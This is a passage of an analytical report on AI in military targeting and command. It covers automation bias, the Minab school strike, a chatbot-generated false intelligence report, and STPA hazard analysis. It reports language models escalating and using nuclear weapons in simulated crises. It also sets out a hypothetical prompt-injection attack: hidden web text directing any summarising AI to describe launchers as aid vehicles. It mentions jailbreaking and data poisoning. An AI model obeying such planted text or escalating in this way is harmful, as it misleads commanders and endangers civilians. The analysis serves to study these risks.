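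Kahn and colleagues conclude from the third row that both groups dismissed good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not reduce their under-reliance. This conclusion is less secure. The researchers say they compared only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they counted 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about the number of *all* the easier rounds with AI advice. If the table includes all those rounds, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The real rate of under-reliance could then be much lower than 44%.

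The researchers also tested whether what people were told about the adviser affected how often they changed their answers. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the public did so at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. But they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets trusted a statement about testing, which is sensible if such statements are true but would mislead an officer whose software has changed since its last test.

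The experiment cannot establish why the cadets did better. The researchers think West Point's training probably helped, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets all attended an American academy and took the survey in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and was surveyed in 2022, when AI tools were far less common. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, in return for a small course bonus. Two of the three researchers had also run the first experiment, using the same task, so the second is not an independent check.

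Automation bias may well be worse in a working headquarters than in the experiment. The experiment's advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had little reason to become complacent, whereas an armed force would field a detector only if it were usually right. Participants also worked alone, and the design could not detect errors of omission. But an officer deciding on a real strike has far more reason to be careful than a cadet earning a fraction of a mark.

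Cadets' general opinions of AI poorly predicted how they used it. They were more enthusiastic than the public about its benefits, but they tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree. To find out whether a staff relies too heavily on software, a commander therefore has to watch how the staff responds when the software gives wrong advice.

### Exercises, games and orders

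Exercises have mostly measured speed. Kahn and colleagues cite work with Maven by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps before 2026, in which twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. The corps also cut the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This is strong evidence that the software saves labour. To measure reliance, though, exercise organisers would have to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the staff caught. A cell of twenty also has fewer people who might know that a building's use has changed.

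Staff often have several AI advisers and learn the result of a decision late, a further difficulty that games can examine. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants took suggestions from a "Defense AI" and an "Offense AI", with 30 seconds for each decision, and afterwards rated how far they would trust each in future. A headquarters faces the same problem when a strike at noon goes wrong because an AI intelligence tool made an error at dawn. If the staff blame the tool that planned the strike, they will start to distrust it and keep trusting the one that made the error.

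Over-reliance can also come from orders. In Gaza, the Israeli military used software called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, operators who approved doubtful targets were following the rules, and training them to resist automation bias would have changed little, because only commanders could have corrected the problem by requiring better evidence.

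### How many false alerts get past a reviewer?

Even a careful reviewer can approve more false alerts than true ones if real targets are rare, as they were for Patriot in 2003. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 1%, or 100, are hostile. It detects 95% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900:

- true alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alerts: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

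Only 95 of the 590 alerts, about one in six, are true. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of the 495 false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. The reviewer approves 495 × 0.2 = 99 false alerts and 95 × 0.9 = 85.5 true ones, so more than half of the approved targets are not hostile.

If time pressure halves the rejection of false alerts to 40%, then 297 of them pass.

| Review | False alerts approved | True alerts approved | False share of approvals |
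|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| Unhurried | 99 | 85.5 | 54% |
| Hurried | 297 | 85.5 | 78% |

The unhurried reviewer would have to reject 98% of false alerts, and still only 10% of true ones, for nine out of ten approved targets to be hostile. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not achieve this, since a sceptical reviewer is likely to reject more true alerts too. The true alerts that the original reviewer rejected, together with the five hostile objects that the software missed, already leave 14.5 hostile objects untouched.

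#### When the reviewer sees the same faulty data

This calculation assumes that a reviewer has the same chance of catching every false alert. A reviewer can catch a misread image by looking at it again, but not an error in a record that both the software and the reviewer rely on.

Suppose that 100 of the 495 false alerts come from an out-of-date list of military buildings, and that the reviewer has only that list to check them against. The reviewer still rejects 80% of the other 395, letting 79 through, but approves all 100 from the old list. In total, 179 false alerts get through instead of 99.

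A second reviewer who is equally careful, and makes mistakes independently of the first, cuts the 79 to about 16. But the second reviewer uses the same list and so approves the same 100, leaving 116 false alerts. If both reviewers could spot every kind of error, only about 20 would remain. One person with a recent photograph or the phone number of someone in the town could catch more of the errors caused by the old list than any number of extra reviewers.

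### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182.

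The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* cited officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for hitting the school with a Tomahawk missile. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and concluded that at least one US missile struck the school. But by early July, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame.

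By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike, so everything known about the causes comes from officials speaking to reporters or from reporters' own investigations. The Pentagon opened the formal investigation in March, and the investigators sent their results to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, in April, according to an official quoted by Egypt Independent. In May, Central Command's chief said the work was "coming to an end", according to *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

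#### Old intelligence and a missed note

The press reports agree most closely on the role of outdated intelligence. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. In *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) identifies the basic problem as a record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

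An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and written a note, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The people choosing targets never saw the note because the systems that held the information were not connected. If the report is right, they did not ignore the note, although some accounts describe "ignored warnings". Better training for the final reviewers would not have brought it to them either.

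The record may also have been old because intelligence agencies had other priorities. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on missiles and on countries such as China. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command. An official later said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

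#### The part played by AI

AI's contribution is much less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Minab School Strike* (Shrivastav) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, which blamed outdated intelligence, reliance on AI, a rushed targeting process and drastic cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) attributes a similar list to the Pentagon's own investigators, but their findings have not been published, so outsiders cannot check how much weight they gave to each cause.

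Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. This could be true even if Maven recommended the school, since the software may have processed a false record as designed.

Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven at the time. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

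David Petraeus, a retired US general, has also said he believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. That is likely, but it leaves open whether the person relied too much on the machine. A human approval is compatible with at least three explanations, each of which calls for a different remedy:

- The reviewer had recent images that showed a school, and accepted the recommendation anyway. This would be automation bias, and better training might help.
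- The reviewer saw only the old record. In that case, the military needed current data and an independent source, and a more sceptical reviewer might still have approved the strike.
- Commanders had set a pace or a standard of evidence that left little room for checking. The responsibility would then lie with the people who set it.

More than one of these explanations may be true. The reports of an unconnected note and an old record fit the second best, and Bloomberg's report of a rushed process fits the third. The public evidence for the first is weak because no published account establishes what the final reviewer saw. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. An analyst in the Minab case could have followed that advice only if something on the screen had looked wrong.

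It is also unclear whether the school would have been safe without AI. A staff working by hand from the same record could have chosen the same building. But it would probably have reached fewer targets that day and might have left a low-priority naval site for later, when someone could have taken a new photograph.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks. Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis also said that developers do not supply features that would help prevent civilian harm because armed forces rarely ask for them.

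## What hazards do generative and agentic systems add?

The false record of the school in Minab existed before any software processed it. Generative AI adds another source of false information, because a model can write a statement that no sensor, record or person supplied. An agent can then store that statement, act on it and pass it to other software before anyone reads it.

### Invented facts and changing answers

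A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Its training makes the resulting sentences plausible, and such sentences are often true, but the procedure does not guarantee that they are. People call the false ones *hallucinations*.

Suppose the division's model summarises forty reports from the past day and adds that rocket launchers moved into the wood north of the road on Tuesday, a claim that appears in none of them. The intelligence officer then watches the drone clip of a lorry under those trees, and the summary seems to confirm the detector's label. The commander hears that two sources agree and approves the strike, although one of them is the unsupported claim in the summary.

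An AI-generated summary can mislead even if it contains no invented facts, for example by leaving out the word "possibly". Staff officers can often recognise a weak report by its gaps and clumsy wording, but they lose that warning sign when a model makes weak and strong reports equally fluent.

Most language models also pick each piece of text partly at random, so two officers who ask whether the lorry is a launcher may get different answers. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for advice in a fictional crisis. For most of them, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did.

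A generative model can give different answers to the same question, which is dangerous when someone already wants a particular answer. If a model answers "launcher" 30% of the time, an officer who asks up to five times and stops at the first "launcher" will get that answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The commander sees only the last answer. An officer who recorded all five answers would have learned that the model's answer was unstable.

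A system's answers can also change when the supplier replaces the model. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. At that pace, last month's test results may come from a different model than the one now in use.

### Hostile text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate them. An enemy can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a document that the model will process. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

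For example, an enemy who expects the division to search local websites could post a shipping notice containing an instruction in white letters on a white background, directing any AI system that summarises the page to describe all lorries on the northern road as aid vehicles. An agent collects the page, follows the instruction and leaves a real launcher out of its summary, so the commander never learns about the launcher and it keeps firing. The same method could also cause a lorry carrying flour to be misidentified as a target.

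An instruction planted in a generative system's input can change the system's task. If the system is an agent with tools, the instruction can also make it alter a record or send information elsewhere, so the risk grows with the agent's permissions. Narrow AI can also be fooled, but a decoy such as a painted wooden launcher only causes it to mislabel one object.

### Memory and long tasks

Intelligence staffs usually grade a source's reliability and keep observations apart from conclusions, but an agent's memory may do neither. For example, an agent might infer from where a lorry parked that it "probably supports the rocket battalion" and save that as a note. When the agent later retrieves the note for a new assessment, it might drop the "probably" and list the lorry's link to the battalion as a known fact.

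The effect on probability can be large. Suppose the staff think the lorry is equally likely to be a launcher or harmless, and then receive one observation that is four times as likely if it is a launcher. The chance of a launcher rises to 80%. If the agent's note about that observation comes back as a separate piece of evidence, the odds become 16 to 1 and the chance appears to be 94%, even though nobody has seen anything new.

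Errors also build up within a single task. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 40 steps without a mistake about 67% of the time. Agents can correct some of their own mistakes, and one that corrected half of them would finish with no uncorrected mistakes about 82% of the time.

The remaining mistakes may be hard to spot. If an agent converts a map reference wrongly at step five, it will request pictures of the wrong village, find a lorry there, choose a weapon within range and calculate the blast around that spot. The finished proposal will be consistent because every later step used the same wrong location, so a reviewer who checks only whether its parts agree will miss the mistake.

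### One model in several headquarters

Armed forces may want different units to get the same advice. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sets out a US Army research vision in which software generates *courses of action*, the alternative plans that a staff compares before the commander chooses one. The model is the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who trained officers so alike that they could predict one another's actions without communicating. Shared software could help units do this when the enemy is jamming their communications.

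In one fictional scene, a major under attack sees three alternative plans and knows that the other units probably have the same plan at the top of their lists. A "unity of effort meter" shows how well the units are coordinated.

That would be valuable if the top plan were sound. But if the software misidentified a diversion as the main attack, each unit would receive the same bad plan, and the meter would show excellent coordination. Two headquarters that use the same model can make the same mistake even with different data, because the tendency to make it comes from the model. A corps that uses its own copy to verify the division's conclusion therefore gets a weaker check than it seems to.

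### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) described a case on 18 September 2026 in which a false report written with the help of AI set a military operation in motion.

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot in the spring, during the war with Iran. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

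The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that commanders treated a report about a Chinese ship's cargo as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

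#### The sources

CNN did not name any of the sources for this account. According to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

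So the evidence for the preparations is stronger than the evidence for the claim about war, which is one person's judgement of what China would have done. Boarding the ship would have been a serious incident even if it had not led to war.

No official has publicly confirmed the account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying information originated, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command also did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

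Days later, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate both this case and the Minab strike, and to find out whether the military had failed to disclose other serious errors. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination". The letter cites public reporting and does not independently confirm CNN's account, though Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, may know more.

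CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that the public also does not know exactly how the analyst used the AI or how officials found the error. The published accounts do not include the analyst's question or the chatbot's full answer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answer contained a warning that the analyst left out.

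#### The model's part and the people's part

The chatbot contributed the wrong identification. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, but "misidentified" could also mean that the chatbot misread a real entry in the manifest, since many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. The difference matters for prevention because anyone could catch an invented item by checking the manifest, but it might take a specialist in nuclear equipment to recognise that a real item was harmless.

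The rest of the failure was in how people checked and distributed the answer. The analyst apparently did not verify it before sending it. Reformatting it made the problem worse, because readers were used to trusting reports in that format. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Different organisations use different systems and safety procedures.

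Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI, she said, makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

The failure was probably mostly human and organisational. People who deploy chatbots know that they sometimes give wrong answers, and the military could have decided how to check an answer before it reached commanders. Still, a more accurate chatbot would have prevented this incident, and one that quoted the relevant line of the manifest might have made the error easy to see.

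People also stopped the operation, but this is weak evidence that human review works, because the aircraft were already flying and the reason for the closer look is not public. It may have come from a routine check or one sceptical officer. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead more analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough verification. Nobody has published a count of the errors that officials caught, and those they missed cannot be counted.

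### Boulanin's assessment of weapon systems

The analyst's chatbot had no control over a weapon. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, Boulanin (2025) asks what could happen if generative AI were part of a weapon or targeting-support software. The paper is part of a series for an international commission that the Dutch government set up, but the commission does not necessarily share its views.

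Boulanin begins with three abilities that generative AI could improve, then considers how each could fail.

| Ability | Possible benefit | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The system describes how people and objects in a scene relate, which could help it distinguish fighters from civilians or the wounded. | Inaccurate artificial training images lead a weapon to mistake civilians for targets. |
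| Human-machine interaction | A robot turns a spoken order into a plan, or talks to soldiers who want to surrender. | The system misinterprets the order, or fails to recognise a surrender in a language it handles badly. |
| Adaptiveness | A weapon draws on general knowledge and changes its plan when it meets something unexpected. | The system develops subgoals that depart from the commander's intent or break the law. |

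The same abilities that make these systems useful also cause their failures. A weapon that can replan is useful because it can respond to situations its designers did not foresee, but this means they cannot predict everything it will do. A misread order could send it into territory it was supposed to avoid, which could escalate a conflict.

All these failures are *accidental risks*, in which a system causes harm even though people use it as intended. Boulanin traces such risks to poor technical performance, human error and wider side effects. He considers poor technical performance especially relevant to generative AI, because models hallucinate and no robust methods exist for estimating the likelihood of an untrustworthy output.

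*Misuse and adversarial risks* come from people who exploit the system. An enemy might poison its training data or "jailbreak" it by wording an input to get past its restrictions. Boulanin notes that existing models learn largely from the internet, where anyone can plant text.

*Structural risks* arise from broader conditions rather than single events. If many armed forces rely on autonomous systems, wars may move faster and leave less time to stop escalation, even when each system works as designed.

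The Chinese ship case fits the first category in two ways, since poor technical performance was followed by human error. The assessment is useful as a checklist, but Boulanin argues from examples and does not measure how often the failures occur. He described military use of generative AI as "nascent" in April 2025, and within eight months the Pentagon had opened its portal to the whole workforce.

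### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries, mainly to find out whether they escalate conflicts.

The early studies used models that are now obsolete. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations where copies of one model played eight invented nations for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each model completed ten runs in each of three scenarios. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

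That experiment had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The people and the models broadly agreed, but the models were more aggressive in some conditions. The simulated team members also disagreed with one another less than real people do, so a model may be a poor substitute for a staff discussion.

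In 2025, Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. Their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* found that Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models also often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A headquarters may therefore unknowingly get more or less aggressive advice depending on which supplier it chooses.

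Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Deadlines changed behaviour considerably. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when time was running out.

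These results do not mean that a headquarters using a language model would be likely to start a nuclear war. Payne ran only 21 games, all about nuclear crises, and suppliers have since replaced the three models with newer ones. The games had no real consequences, and the models' training text includes many stories and strategy books in which crises end in war. Payne's models also had full command, whereas a staff officer normally asks a model for options that a commander can refuse.

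A model's tendency to escalate could still reach a commander through the options it drafts. If it drafts five courses of action and all of them are attacks, the commander is given no option to wait or back down. A staff can test for this by giving the model past crises that ended peacefully and checking whether its options include what the leaders did. The effect of deadlines deserves the same attention, since a headquarters is most likely to want a machine's help when it is short of time.

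### What the same models can do for a staff

Generative AI can also reduce some of these risks. A model can compare a draft with every report it cites and mark unsourced sentences. It can also search thousands of documents for one that contradicts the current assessment, which no shift of analysts has time to do. Before Minab, such a search might have found the analyst's 2019 note about the changes at the site. The Decoder observes that AI is supposed to close gaps of this kind. However, a model can search only the systems it has access to, and this note was in an unconnected one.

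After the strike, Palantir upgraded the Maven software to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites. The number of errors this catches is not public.

An officer can also ask a model to argue the other side, for example by making the best case that a ship is carrying ordinary machinery and listing the evidence that would settle the matter. People often avoid this job because it means contradicting a superior. Asking for an opposing case also partly makes up for the lack of disagreement that Lamparth and colleagues found, although a second copy of the same model may miss the same things as the first.

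Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that faster AI-enabled analysis let the command's forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago. He also warned that enemies with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

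#### Measured benefits in planning

Planning is the area where armed forces have measured a benefit. McDowell and colleagues want software that produces detailed courses of action almost instantly and revises them as people respond, for example by sketching on a map, adding a limit such as a minimum height above the mountains, or marking part of a plan as bad. Their paper contains no measurements, but one of the team, Vinicius Goecks, built an early version called COA-GPT with Nicholas Waytowich. In 2024 the two tested it in a military scenario inside the computer game *StarCraft II*, where it produced plans within seconds.

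The US Air Force has compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH. In September 2025 an Air Force general said the software had produced more options than people, and much faster, but not all were viable. After a later round, the Air Force reported that machine recommendations had made decisions up to 90% faster. The best software's options were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes.

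This is a large improvement, and it weakens the assumption that faster planning must produce worse plans. But the 97% comes from the best of several products, so it probably overstates how well a typical one would do. The Air Force also ran the trials and published the results itself. In such a trial, a plan is viable if it would work given correct information. The plan to board the Chinese ship may have been viable in that sense. The finished report looked like any other, so a person or a second model would have had to check the manifest to stop the plan earlier.

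## How does a systems-theory hazard analysis of such a team work?

A staff can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for missing checks, such as one against the ship's manifest, before anything goes wrong. This requires working out who directs whom, what information each person and machine has, and how news of a mistake would reach each of them. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents as failures to control a system's behaviour.

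### Safety as a problem of control

In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls such properties *emergent* because they arise from the way the parts interact, so examining one part at a time cannot reveal them. In one of its examples, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would pick a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. The pilot followed the plan and the software worked as designed, but it fired a live missile because an antenna stood between the dummy and the target.

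More reliable parts would not have stopped that launch. The designers needed to enforce a limit on what the whole system could do, such as "no live missile may leave the aircraft during a test". STAMP's term for such a limit is a *safety constraint*.

A *controller*, which can be a person, a machine or an organisation, enforces constraints by sending *control actions* to whatever it controls. It receives *feedback* about the results and chooses its next action using its *process model*, a picture of the current state of what it controls. Engineers usually call a person's process model a mental model, while a program's may be a few stored numbers. For example, a commander orders a battery to fire, a drone films the impact, and the commander's picture of the target changes from "active" to "destroyed". If the drone filmed the wrong building, even a sensible commander will base the next decision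 on a false picture.

*A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), an MIT thesis, applies these ideas to the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado. In STAMP's terms, the crew's process model was that the Tornado was an incoming missile, and they never received the feedback that could have corrected it, which was a transponder reply.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in the same way. Operators restarting a reactor thought it was warming up too slowly, so they added heat. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, much as the Vincennes crew's display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but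 this trapped the gas. Everyone also believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid used for warming. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. This definition gives a commander little help in choosing between two risks, unlike the usual one, which is based on likelihood and severity.

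### How STPA differs from older methods

STPA applies STAMP in four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Model the *control structure*, meaning who controls what and what feedback they get.
3. Identify *unsafe control actions*, the commands that would lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Find *loss scenarios*, the reasons why those commands might occur or why a good command might have no effect.

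The older methods mostly start from parts that fail. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list every part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. For a targeting system, the list might include a frozen camera, a server without power and a radio that drops messages.

In *fault tree analysis*, engineers work down from an unwanted event, such as a rocket hitting a school, through combinations of causes to basic failures whose probabilities they can estimate. Suppose the strike requires a recognition model to mislabel the school, which happens once in 20 cases, and the reviewing officer to miss the mistake, which happens once in 5. The tree then gives a probability of 1/20 × 1/5, or 1 in 100. But if the officer relies on the same faulty record as the model, the true figure will be close to 1 in 20.

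Leveson and Thomas also object that these calculations treat failures as random, which does not suit software or people. The calculations can be badly wrong even for hardware. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

A fault tree can include an event such as "record out of date", but only if the analyst thinks of it. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, describe using a version of STPA on the US ballistic missile defence system. They point out that fault tree analysis doesn't help analysts decide which events to include, so the result depends on their experience. STPA gives analysts a set of questions to work through for every command.

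A diagram in slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, assigns FMEA to reliability problems that don't make a system unsafe, and STPA to safety problems that arise even when the system is reliable. Engineers can use either STPA or a fault tree when a failure also makes the system unsafe. Even if STPA finds more hazards, as its developers say, a brigade would still want FMEA to decide which radio needs a spare.

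### Step 1: losses and hazards

In a hypothetical brigade headquarters, drones and radars send data to a recognition model, which labels vehicles and buildings. A language-model assistant drafts a target list from these labels, reports and site records. A targeting officer reviews the list, the commander approves each engagement, and the fires unit, a rocket battery, shoots and reports back.

Analysts begin by asking who has something to lose. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, gives a list for a US Army aircraft programme that includes commanders, command-post staff, aircrew, ground troops and noncombatants. It leaves out the enemy, since causing the enemy losses is the purpose of the system. For the brigade, the losses are:

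- **L-1:** Civilians die.
- **L-2:** Friendly troops die.
- **L-3:** The mission fails.
- **L-4:** The conflict escalates without anyone intending it.

The analysts then describe the states of the whole brigade that could lead to these losses. An approval is "live" while the battery may still act on it.

- **H-1:** The brigade has a live approval to fire on a place where the weapon would hit civilians or a protected site (L-1, L-4).
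- **H-2:** The brigade has a live approval to fire on a place where the weapon would hit friendly troops (L-2, L-3).
- **H-3:** An enemy weapon is free to attack although the brigade could lawfully stop it (L-1, L-2, L-3).
- **H-4:** The brigade has a live approval to fire outside its authority, for example across a border (L-4).

Leveson and Thomas set several tests for a hazard. It must describe the whole system, so "the recognition model mislabels a school" is a possible cause of H-1 rather than a hazard. Analysts who name causes this early tend to overlook others. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent. Loaded rockets are dangerous, but they fail this test because the brigade cannot fight without them.

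The choice of losses affects every later step of the analysis. Pereira and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional missile interceptor system and a single hazard, accidental launch. They examine "fire enable", a command that allows a launch station to accept targets, and conclude that omitting it does not contribute to the hazard because no launch can follow. They mention only briefly that the omission might compromise the mission. The brigade's list of losses includes friendly deaths and mission failure, so withholding fire can be as unsafe as firing.

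Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. For H-2, the brigade must not have a live approval to fire on a place where the weapon would hit friendly troops. If that constraint is violated, a second one requires the brigade to detect the error and cancel the approval before the battery fires.

### Step 2: the control structure

Analysts usually draw the control structure as a diagram with the highest authority at the top. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. A table can hold the same information.

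| Controller | Control actions | Feedback received | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approve, hold or cancel an engagement | Reviewed target list, battery's reports | What is at the aim point now, and who is nearby |
| Targeting officer | Give tasks to the assistant; accept, change or reject entries; request another drone flight | Draft list, images, site records | Where each entry came from and how old it is |
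| Language-model assistant | Query databases; select and rank entries | Labels from the recognition model, reports, site records | The source, date and certainty of each item |
| Fires unit | Aim, fire or stop | Weapon status, drone film of the impact | Which approvals are still live |

The recognition model has no row because it commands nothing. It belongs to the feedback path, like the drones.

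Leveson and Thomas use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback that controller needs. The commander, for example, has to withdraw an approval when friendly troops come near the target, and so needs reports of their positions. Suppose that in this brigade the reports go to the operations staff's map and nothing connects the map to the target list. An analyst drawing the control structure would find that gap before analysing any commands. Mutuel reports a similar result from the Army's work on future helicopters and related aircraft, where the analysis identified missing interfaces between systems.

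An arrow means only that a route for the message exists. The sender may forget to use it, and the recipient may disobey.

Analysts could draw the assistant's list of candidates either as feedback or as a control action, because the assistant formally advises the targeting officer but also selects which candidates the officer will see. Leveson and Thomas think that choosing the wrong label seldom affects the results much, because an analyst who misses a problem with a command will usually find it in the fourth step as a problem with feedback.

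Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. The brigade's site records come from an intelligence agency that the brigade cannot command, so the agency lies outside the boundary. The brigade can still refuse to use old records. Analysts studying the whole Pentagon could include the agency and ask how it chooses which records to update. Press reports about Minab suggest that this question is important.

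### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analysts now take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The table does this for "approve engagement".

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
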